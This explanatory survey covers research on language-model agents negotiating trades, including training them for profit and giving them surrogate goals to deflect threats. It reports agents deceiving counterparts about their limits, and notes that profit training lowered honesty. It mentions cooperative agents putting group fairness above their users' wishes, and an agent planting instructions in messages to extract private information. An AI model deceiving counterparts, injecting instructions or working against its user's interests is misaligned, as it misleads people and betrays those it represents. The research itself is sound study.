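| Agent | First offer | Last offer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, when both are informed | 88% | 52% |
| Seller, when both are informed | 88% | 45% |
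| Uninformed buyer | 129% | 64% |
| Uninformed seller | 146% | 63% |
| Informed buyer facing an uninformed seller | 80% | 31% |
| Informed seller facing an uninformed buyer | 82% | 32% |

Suppose the seller's reservation price for the rice is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55. When both sides know this, a typical buyer opens at about $1.76, close to the seller's limit. An uninformed buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10. The typical uninformed agent opened about a fifth of the way into such a range from the end that favoured it, so this buyer would bid $1.38. The seller would lose money at that price, but the buyer loses nothing if the seller refuses while there are rounds left. The two sides then move towards each other from a starting point that favours the buyer.

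Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Schelling's idea that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, since ignorance acts like a commitment to a tough position. The comparison is limited because Schelling's buyer cannot go above $16,000, whereas the uninformed agents conceded more than any others. Between their first and last offers, uninformed buyers conceded about 65% of the surplus and uninformed sellers about 83%. They still came out ahead because their first offers were so extreme.

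The informed side also bargained more softly than it did when both sides were informed. The researchers suggest that an agent may prefer to settle when it knows a deal is possible, but agents in the full-information condition knew this too and held out for more. The difference appeared mostly after the first round, once the informed agent had seen an extreme opening offer, so the agent may have been reacting to that offer rather than to the information.

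A repeat of the experiment with GPT-5.2 tested how much the messages mattered by letting the agents exchange only prices. The uninformed buyer's share in completed deals fell from about 68% to 60%, while the uninformed seller's share barely changed, from 57% to 56%. Persuasion therefore helped the uninformed buyer, but most of the remaining advantage came from the price offers.

The pattern may not hold for every model or every kind of uncertainty. Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model, did not show it: when only the seller knew both prices, the seller got the larger share. The researchers also didn't vary the width of the price ranges. If an uninformed buyer knew the seller's limit to within a few cents, it would have little room for an extreme opening bid.

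### Misleading messages

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also measured how truthful the agents were about their own limits. GPT-5.2 read each conversation, along with both reservation prices, and scored honesty from 0 to 4. An outright lie scored 0, a misleading but technically true claim scored 1, and withholding unfavourable facts without misleading anyone scored 2. Higher scores went to agents that were open about their limits or helped the other side at their own expense.

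When only one side knew both prices, the judge's scores for that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model. The judge also scored how readily the uninformed side believed what it read. Those scores averaged between 2.2 and 2.7, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them.

A lie could help an agent in a single negotiation. In one trial where neither side knew the other's price, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could accept as little as $1.32 for a loaf of bread but told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30. They traded at $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus. On average, though, the informed agents got the smaller share even though they misled their partners. The uninformed agents made tough offers even when they replied trustingly.

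The exact scores depend on the judge. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, rescored all the trials and ranked the experiments in almost the same order as the first judge, GPT-5.2 (correlation 0.98). But when the Claude models and GPT-5.2 were the ones bargaining, GLM classed 10–25% of the informed side's conduct as outright lying, while GPT-5.2 as judge classed only 4–7% that way.

One of the researchers then scored 20 conversations without seeing the judges' scores. His scores exactly matched GPT-5.2's 27% of the time and those of a third judge, Claude Fable 5, 56% of the time. He was stricter than all three judges. The sample was small, and many of the conversations were chosen because the judges disagreed on them, but the result suggests that GPT-5.2 was too lenient. The comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single score.

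### Training a model to earn more

The models so far had no special training in haggling. Miceli-Barone and colleagues next trained Qwen3-8B to increase its profit, as follows:

1. The model negotiates 16 times over the same item at the same reservation prices.
2. The training program ranks the 16 results by the trained side's share of the surplus, and a failed deal counts as zero.
3. The program makes the model's responses in the better negotiations more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

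The reward did not depend on honesty. The researchers used two update rules, GRPO and CISPO, which limit the size of each change to the model in different ways. They first trained one role at a time. The trained agent knew both prices and faced an untrained copy that knew only its own price.

The table shows how training changed the results under those conditions. The price change is expressed as a fraction of the surplus, so −0.45 means the average price fell by 45% of the gap between the two reservation prices.

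| Trained side | Update rule | Change in price | Change in honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

After training, each agent moved the price in its own favour and was less honest. The training used only cheap goods, but the price moved in the same direction for goods costing anything from a few dollars to thousands.

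The CISPO seller went further and closed deals at an average price above the buyer's limit, so the average deal was slightly worse for the buyer than no deal. If the seller's limit for the rice were $1.65 and the buyer's were $2.55, the average price would be about $2.57. The same buyer had kept 63% of the surplus against an untrained seller. The CISPO seller's success rate in closing deals also fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller.

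Training sometimes changed the prices a model asked for rather than its messages. In one example, a trained seller had a limit of $4.52 for a bag of salt and the buyer had a limit of $6.17. The seller wrote that it wanted a fair price that would benefit both parties, and asked for $7.00. They traded at $6.50 in the second round. The untrained model's messages were just as bland, but the judge gave the trained seller a 0 for honesty and the untrained one a 2. Some of the measured fall in honesty may therefore reflect tougher prices rather than more false statements.

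Removing the messages affected the two roles differently. The CISPO seller still got high prices but closed far fewer deals. Its success rate fell from 76% to 30% when only the seller knew both prices, and from 63% to 2.5% when only the buyer did.

Removing the messages raised the CISPO buyer's average price from 22% of the surplus below the midpoint to almost exactly the midpoint. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the trained buyer had learned to exploit the text, but the evidence is mixed. In the same condition, the GRPO buyer's price stayed about 15% below the midpoint with or without messages. Even without messages, the CISPO buyer did better than an untrained one, which paid about 22% above the midpoint.

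### Training both sides together

The researchers also trained a single model in both roles, rewarding each side for its own profit. Each copy's opponent therefore changed during training, unlike the fixed strong opponent used in other training. The two copies did not settle on even splits. When neither knew the other's price, training moved the average price towards the seller by 15% of the surplus under GRPO and 23% under CISPO. Untrained Qwen3-8B already favoured the seller in all four information conditions, so training may have amplified an existing bias.

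The seller's gain was smaller than the buyer's loss. When two CISPO copies met and only the buyer knew both prices, the seller's average payoff rose by 0.15 of the surplus and the buyer's fell by 0.22. When only one side was informed, negotiations with a jointly trained seller produced up to 0.14 less total surplus than before training, because fewer ended in a deal.

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem does not explain these lost deals, because it applies only when the two price ranges overlap. The rice seller never needs more than $2.10 and the buyer can always pay at least $2.10, so both could always accept a fixed price of $2.10. This would need no subsidy, and neither side would have a reason to lie because neither would have to report anything.

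It is also an equilibrium for the buyer to bid $2.10 and the seller to ask $2.10. A buyer who bid less would get no deal, and one who bid more would pay more. The agents had enough information to find this price, since every prompt that left out a reservation price gave its range. The price would not always be fair. If the seller's limit were $2.00 and the buyer's $3.00, the seller would gain 10 cents and the buyer 90. But the deals failed because the two demands were incompatible, as can happen in the Nash demand game.

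### Knowing what the other side wants

In the rice trade, the sides could only divide the surplus. Other deals have several terms, some of which matter more to one side and some to the other, so both sides can gain if each gives way on what it cares about least. Knowing the other side's priorities should help a negotiator find such exchanges.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this by having two copies of Qwen3-235B bargain over a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery time, model and warranty. The researchers gave one agent, both or neither a ranked list of the other's priorities, and ran 100 trials in each condition. In the table, a payoff of 0 means an agent did no better than walking away, and 1 means it got the best possible contract for its side.

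| Who has the other's list | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Failed talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller raised the buyer's average payoff by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. However, these averages seem to cover only completed deals, since the reported standard errors are too small for data with so many payoffs of zero. If failed talks count as zero, informing the seller lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and hardly changes the buyer's, which goes from 0.57 to 0.56.

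The agents understood what they had been told. Halfway through the talks, more than 70% of the informed buyers' stated beliefs about the seller's main priorities were correct. But sellers in particular tended to offer the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price.

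The final price followed the first proposed price much more closely than it followed how much the agents cared about price. This fits with the rice experiment, where an extreme opening offer helped more than accurate information did.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem by making each agent name a concession and a demand before every offer. Among informed agents, failed talks rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. The agents could describe a sensible exchange but didn't carry it out over several rounds.

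### A buyer who always knows more

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a supply chain in which a retailer buys from a supplier. The retailer knows whether demand will be high or low, while the supplier knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. Because the retailer is always the informed side, the experiment can't measure how much it gains from knowing demand, but it does show other factors that affect the split.

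The study covered 9,840 negotiations with nine models from three companies. In the main experiment, where each model played itself, the buyer got 53.5% of the surplus on average. The buyer got 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. These differences persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers.

Patience also affected the split, as in Rubinstein's model. The prompts told both agents each other's discount factor. When the supplier was much more patient, the buyer's equilibrium share was 13% of the surplus, but it got 40% when the models bargained. When the buyer was much more patient, its equilibrium share was 91%, but it got 71%.

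The factors in Liang and Xu's analysis explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, and the level of demand for 2%. The analysis didn't include the company behind the model as a factor.

Private information also didn't keep buyers from accepting loss-making contracts. They did so in 5.1% of negotiations, compared with 1.4% for suppliers, probably because a buyer has to estimate how much it will sell, while a supplier only has to compare the payment with its costs. Nearly all of the loss-making contracts came from two older models without built-in reasoning.

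Unlike the rice experiment, some of the negotiations paired models from different companies. As a buyer, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 91% of the surplus when the seller was a copy of itself, but only about 60% when the seller was one of OpenAI's or Google's best models, so much of its apparent strength as a buyer came from its weakness as a seller. The advantage of uninformed agents in the rice trade could likewise shrink or grow against a different model.

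### When information does pay

Information helps an agent more when that agent also makes the final offer. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten models take turns bargaining over a single item. The buyer's value and the seller's cost both ranged from 20 to 100, and the researchers kept only pairs that could gain from a trade. They limited the talks to two, four or six messages. The last message could only accept or refuse, so the agent that opened also made the last offer.

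With only two messages, an offer and a reply, the bargaining is an ultimatum game. In all ten models, sellers who made the offer earned more when they alone knew both sides' numbers than when each side knew only its own number and that a profitable deal existed. When the buyer made the offer, knowing both numbers did not help the seller in nine of the ten models. Moving first had an extreme effect when both sides knew both numbers. GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it.

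Most models divided the surplus more evenly when they had more messages, but Grok 4.7 was an exception. Even with six messages and full information, its sellers averaged 98.7% of the surplus when they went first and 17.4% when the buyer did.

In the rice trade, both sides made an offer in every round, so neither could give the other an ultimatum. This may be one reason the informed side did so much worse there, but it is probably not the only one, because Miceli-Barone and colleagues report similar results from preliminary trials with alternating offers.

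The values in this experiment could overlap, so hidden information could prevent deals, as the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem predicts. In one negotiation, each side knew only its own number. Claude Sonnet 5, the seller, had a cost of 22.4 but refused a bid of 25, falsely claiming it was below its cost, and then refused a final bid of 26. The item was worth 26.6 to the buyer, GPT-5.1, so both lost a profitable trade. Rational players would often lose such a trade too. With values from 20 to 100, the linear rules of Chatterjee and Samuelson produce a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 20.

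Erdogan and colleagues also tested auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submit one price, with no second round. Every agent had the ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost. In the four models tested, giving exact numbers only to the sellers raised the sellers' share of the gains, and giving them only to the buyers lowered it. An extreme offer is risky here because the agent cannot revise it. This risk removes the advantage uninformed agents had in the rice trade, and exact information lets an agent judge how extreme its offer can safely be.

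Nine of the ten models achieved a smaller total gain when everyone had exact numbers than when they knew only the rankings. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94.6% of the maximum with rankings to 64.1% with exact numbers, and Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. If an item is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40, a buyer who knows the cost might bid 50 while a seller who knows the value might ask for 70, so they don't trade. Each knows enough to demand most of the surplus but doesn't know how much the other will demand.

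## Language models trained to trade against a stronger opponent

When two copies of one model haggle, as in the rice trade, neither is the better bargainer. But an agent that handles a purchase for someone will often face an agent built on a different model. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) measured how much the difference between models matters in a tournament of five models. They then trained two small models to bargain against a larger one.

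### A market where some deals are not worth making

The agents trade goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. The seller posts a price, and the two sides take turns for up to ten rounds. An agent makes, accepts or refuses an offer by calling a function in the program that runs the negotiation. Messages go through a separate function, so a price mentioned in a message is not binding, and the program can calculate each side's gain without interpreting the text.

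Each agent knows its own reservation price and the item's past high and low prices, but not the other agent's reservation price. If the item has sold for between $100 and $150, the seller's reservation price is between $60 and $90 and the buyer's is between $40 and $155. In a third of the tournament's scenarios, the seller's reservation price is higher than the buyer's, so the right result is no deal, but the agents aren't told when this is the case.

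Bergemann and colleagues measured how often an agent accepts a price that leaves it worse off than no deal, its share of the surplus in deals where neither side loses, and the deal rate. The deal rate should be high when a deal is worth making and zero when it isn't.

The five models, all from 2025, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each bought from and sold to every model, including itself, over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus in percent; the seller got the rest.

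| Buyer | o3 sells | Gemini Pro sells | GPT-4.1 sells | Gemini Flash sells | DeepSeek sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 28.8 | 36.6 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6 | 23.4 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | 22.5 | 26.5 | 40.4 | 37.3 | 48.5 |
| Gemini Flash | 11.6 | 16.8 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 36.5 |

Suppose an item is worth $200 to the buyer and $100 to the seller. At these averages, Gemini Flash would pay o3 about $188 for it, while o3 would pay DeepSeek about $138.

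Sellers did better in 20 of the 25 pairings, probably because they name the first price. The size of this advantage depended on the model, so equally strong bargainers didn't always split the surplus evenly. Two copies of DeepSeek nearly did, but when o3 bargained with its own copy, the seller took two thirds. In one of the most even results, Gemini Pro got 49.9% when buying from GPT-4.1 because it was the stronger bargainer, which made up for the seller's advantage.

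### How a falling price sorts buyers

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its own limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then came down faster. With each new offer, o3 gave up 55% of the gap between its price and its limit, compared with 43% for Gemini Pro. If both had a limit of $100 and kept to these averages, their prices would be:

| Seller | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
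|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | $304 | $192 | $141 | $119 |
| Gemini Pro | $206 | $160 | $134 | $120 |

By the fourth offer, the two sellers would be asking almost the same price, but o3 would have had three chances to sell for more. This helps explain why o3 didn't lose deals by opening with an extreme price. When a deal was worth making, o3 sold 95.6% of the time, the highest rate of any seller. Gemini Pro had the lowest, at 91.7%.

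Bergemann and colleagues describe o3's method as price discrimination, or charging different buyers different prices for the same thing. A seller with one fixed price has to choose between losing the buyers who can't afford it and undercharging those who would pay more. A seller who keeps lowering the price avoids this choice, selling at $192 to a buyer who accepts that price and at $119 to one who can pay only $120.

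Lowering the price gradually only works on buyers who accept early. A buyer willing to pay $200 can instead wait for the price to drop to $119. Every pairing used the same items, so the differences within a column of the first table come from how the buyers bargained rather than what the items were worth to them. The models differed mainly in how willing they were to hold out for a lower price.

Gemini Flash conceded fastest. Each new bid closed 67% of the gap between its last bid and its limit, compared with 47% for o3. If both had a limit of $200 and opened at $100, Flash's next two bids would be $167 and $189, and o3's would be $147 and $172. Flash got the smallest average share of any buyer, 24.3%.

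Flash also closed the fewest deals, 86.4%, although a buyer who concedes quickly might be expected to close more. Bergemann and colleagues link this to Flash's impatience, since its negotiations were the shortest. If Flash can pay at most $130 and o3 is asking $141, Flash soon can't raise its offer any further, and if it quits then, it never sees the price of $119.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Flash closed 91.5% of its deals with o3 and only 83.3% with DeepSeek, which had the lowest opening prices. As a seller, Flash conceded almost as fast as o3 and closed 94.9%. The evidence linking quick concessions to lost deals therefore comes from one model in one role.

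### Deals that should not have happened

Hard bargaining also pushed some sellers into losses. In the scenarios with no worthwhile deal, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own minimum price in 23 of 200 negotiations, and Gemini Flash did so in 19. o3 never did so when selling to a copy of itself. When the buyer was any model other than o3, sellers accepted a loss in at most 0.4% of these scenarios.

These sellers would have been better off with no deal, so o3 exploited them more than if it had only taken most of a surplus. They had enough information to recognize a bad deal, since every agent knew its own limit and had instructions in its prompt to calculate its gain before accepting any offer.

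### Training that taught toughness and then removed it

Bergemann and colleagues next trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small open-weight models, in two stages:

1. **Imitation.** Two copies of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, haggled with each other, and the small models learned to reproduce each turn from what came before it.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The small models bargained against GPT-4.1, which did not change. As in the rice trade, they learned from repeated negotiations over the same item, here eight at a time.

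The table shows results against GPT-4.1 when a deal was worth making. Each cell gives the deal rate and then the trained model's share of the surplus in completed deals.

| Model and role | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70%, 22% | 86%, 41% | 70%, 20% |
| 8B seller | 80%, 33% | 70%, 61% | 78%, 32% |
| 14B buyer | 97%, 23% | 72%, 45% | 96%, 22% |
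| 14B seller | 97%, 39% | 49%, 58% | 99%, 40% |

Imitation raised every share, nearly doubling most of them, but it lowered the deal rate for all except the 8B buyer. Reinforcement learning then reversed almost all of these gains and losses. The pattern was the same against o3-mini, which the models had not been trained against.

Imitation seems to have taught the 8B buyer to scale its offers to the item's price. On the cheapest fifth of items, where there is little room to bargain, the untrained buyer got 1.8% of the surplus against o3-mini. After imitation it got 31.5%, about as much as on expensive items.

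Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the reward. The price-dependent part is the agent's share of the surplus if it makes a good deal, and zero otherwise. If a seller with a limit of $100 gets a final offer of $90, it earns zero whether it refuses or accepts and loses $10. Accepting an offer can bring a reward but never a penalty, so the training favours closing deals.

This explains well why loss-making deals returned. In scenarios with no worthwhile deal, the untrained 8B seller sold at a loss to o3-mini 4% of the time. Imitation cut this to 0.25%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 6.5%. The larger 14B seller stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

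The explanation works less well for the lost surplus. When a deal is worth making, the reward measures the model's share and is higher for a better price. Yet reinforcement learning lowered the average share in three of the four cases. With failed deals counted as zero, the 8B buyer's share against GPT-4.1 fell from 35% after imitation to 14% after reinforcement learning, the 8B seller's from 43% to 25%, and the 14B buyer's from 32% to 21%. Only the 14B seller's rose, from 29% to 40%.

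Other parts of the reward may be responsible. An agent could earn 1.5 of the 2.5 points without gaining any surplus, by writing valid function calls and bargaining consistently. The consistency check took points off an agent that accepted worse terms than it had refused earlier, and an agent that accepts the first tolerable offer avoids this penalty. Bergemann and colleagues didn't train with a different reward, so their results can't show which part mattered. They recommend an explicit penalty for deals beyond an agent's limit.

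### A reward with a penalty for bad deals

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used such a penalty. They trained a buyer, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B, against an untrained copy of itself. The program stopped the seller from ever selling below cost. After a deal, the buyer's reward was

(budget − price) / |budget − cost|,

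with a floor of −1. No deal brought zero. If the buyer offered more than its budget or broke the required format, the negotiation ended with a reward of −1. Walking away from a bad deal was therefore better than accepting it. The reward is verifiable because a program can calculate it from the numbers, without a person or another model judging the conversation.

The buyer trained on 802 Amazon products, with at most six rounds per negotiation, and went through four stages in 60 training steps:

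1. Up to about step 12, it learned to open with much lower bids.
2. Between steps 12 and 20, its bids were so low that many talks failed. Rare bargains offset the failures, so the average reward stopped rising.
3. Between steps 20 and 30, it raised its opening bids slightly and closed more deals.
4. From then on, it lowered its opening bids again, but still closed about 90% of deals by bargaining for longer.

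In one example, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that was listed at $70 and cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then announced that its maximum was $56 and paid that. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, and falsely claimed that it could go no higher. The seller accepted, which gave the buyer 79% of the surplus. Nothing in the reward discouraged the buyer from lying.

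Liu and colleagues tested several buyers on 128 new products, against the same untrained seller.

| Buyer | Average reward | Deal rate | Share of surplus in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 91% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.32 | 92% | 33% |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |

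Kimi K2 has about 30 times as many parameters as the trained model, so a small model with the right training can out-bargain a much larger one. In this test, though, the trained buyer had an advantage because it faced the seller it had trained against.

The trained buyer received an average reward of 0.41 against GPT-5.4 as the seller, an opponent it had never met, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. Liu and colleagues also give 0.41 as the trained buyer's share in completed deals, but the two figures can't both be right because a quarter of the talks failed. If 0.41 is the share, the average reward was about 0.31, still well above 0.18. But the trained buyer closed only 75% of deals, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4 as the buyer, so part of what the seller lost was lost in failed deals and didn't go to the buyer.

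Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to persuasion, but they didn't test the buyer without its messages, and its bids changed at the same time as its wording. The buyer may instead have learned how long this seller would hold out. The seller never adapted during training, so the buyer was like a committed player whose opponent gives way.

When Liu and colleagues told the seller to refuse almost every offer, the trained buyer closed 40% of deals and its average reward fell to 0.12. No other buyer closed more than about 8%. The researchers did not train a seller in the same way, and two such agents might spend much of their time deadlocked, as in the second stage. In the rice trade, training both sides led to fewer deals.

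### Agents that bargained for real people

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that in simulated consumer sales, users with weaker agents lose money to those with stronger ones. Buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more, according to *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, Stanford HAI's account of the same work. In the house sale, 2% of a $17,000 price is $340, or almost 6% of the surplus. One agent, told to spend $500 on an iPhone, agreed to pay $900.

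*Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which agents bargained over real goods on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without checking back with anyone.

The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants did not know about the difference until the end. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, so nobody lost real money by having the weaker agent. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

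In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic cautions that the price effects could be overstated if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

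The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice that they were getting worse deals. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bike would rather have the money than the bike, and she can't tell from the deal that another agent would have got $65.

The rankings are less clear. Participants ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. This split could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real preference for the better agent.

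Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which employees in six offices traded books, re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and also found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Much of what went wrong happened because the agents knew so little about their users. After a five-minute chat, an agent correctly predicted which of two books its user would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

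The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), drawing on a Financial Times report, adds in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* that agents with tough instructions did slightly better in the book market. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. That may have been fair to the group, but those agents put fairness ahead of their own users' preferences.

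The same report describes a harsher tactic from a study by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. In one, an agent planted instructions in its messages to try to make the other reveal private information. Anthropic is now working on norms for such negotiations, including how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side. It has asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while keeping the outcome fair, and has considered having users sign a document that states the agent's task and rules.

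## Language models given substitute goals to make threats less harmful

The agents in Anthropic's markets could refuse any offer and keep what they had. A threat takes that option away, because one side says it will harm the other for refusing. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. A rival, Alice, tells the agent that she will spend $100 on negative ads about Bob unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice runs the ads, she loses $100 and Bob loses customers, so both are worse off than if she had never made the threat.

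Incompatible demands can do the same damage, as when Schelling's bargainers each post a binding offer before the other's letter arrives. In a research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems with the same problem. Each binds a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and they can check each other's commitments only after a delay. Each could promise to back down if the commitments turned out to be incompatible, but that would give the other a reason to demand more. Both may therefore prefer to commit unconditionally, especially since an agent gains so much by committing first against an opponent that adapts.

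### How a substitute goal works

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that threats target something harmless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. Baumann compares the extra goal to a honeypot in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

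Bob could make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on negative ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to work, and carrying it out costs her the same, but Bob loses nothing if his agent refuses and she burns the money.

Suppose the agent gives in to either threat 60% of the time. If Bob leaves the market, Alice gains $200 and he loses $300. The ads would cost him $500. Alice gains $80 on average from either threat. Bob loses $380 on average when she threatens to run the ads, but only $180 when she threatens to burn money.

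Alice has no reason to switch to the substitute threat, though, because both threats are worth the same to her. Bob could give her a reason by having the agent treat $90 burned like $100 spent on ads. Her average gain from the substitute threat would rise to $84, and Bob's average loss would stay at $180. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that such a discount could also compensate her for the risk that the agent doesn't really care about the substitute.

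Bob could instead have his agent refuse every threat. If Alice knew this in time, she would have no reason to threaten him. But if she had already committed to carrying out a threat, Bob would lose $500. A surrogate goal avoids that risk, and because it doesn't make Alice worse off, she has no reason to resist it.

### Putting the goal into a language model

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to threats to burn money as they did to ordinary threats. They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples that taught the model to give in equally often to both kinds of threat. A three-step method used a separate prompt for each step:

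1. The model decides whether the text contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the text with the ordinary threat that the substitute replaced.
3. The model responds to the rewritten text, in a prompt that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

The fourth method was the same except that the researchers fine-tuned the model for the rewriting step. The separate prompts matter because a model that knew the real threat was to burn money might refuse more often, since refusing wouldn't harm its user.

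The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the substitute version, it threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumours. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas, to check that the models hadn't started giving in to every threat.

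The models needed long instructions before their responses to the two kinds of threat could be usefully compared. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, so they trivially treated both kinds alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and measured how often the model gave in. They compared this rate for the substitute threat with the model's original rate for the ordinary threat, and averaged the squared differences. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method was almost as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt altered them.

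This comparison is limited because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and that model refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. The evidence for the three-step method therefore comes mainly from stronger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

### Side effects

A model with this goal might also try to stop money from burning when nobody is making a threat, for example by campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with 1,216 situations in which the model could save money from burning. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the probability that the model would do so.

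| Method | Approximate change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | At most 1–5, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | Slightly over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | 9 |
| Simple prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | Over 10 |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores didn't fall. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests.

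Overall, the three-step method did best. It matched the ordinary responses almost as well as fine-tuning did. It also had fewer side effects, because a text without a substitute threat goes to the model unchanged.

The study tested only the agent that receives the threat, so the results don't show whether a threatener would believe in the substitute or switch to it. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business could also answer negative ads with positive ones. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. The models are also about two years old, and newer ones may follow the simple prompt better.

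### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents play that leaves no party worse off, however the bargaining would have gone without it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) explain the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's representative decides whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. Sending an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so by default both send one, and they go to war if both demand the desert.

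The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first, then Bobbesia's.

| Who demands the desert | Default, with armies | New game, as the representatives value it | New game, real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (−3, −3) | (−3, −3) | (1, 1) |
| Only Aliceland | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
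| Only Bobbesia | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Neither | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

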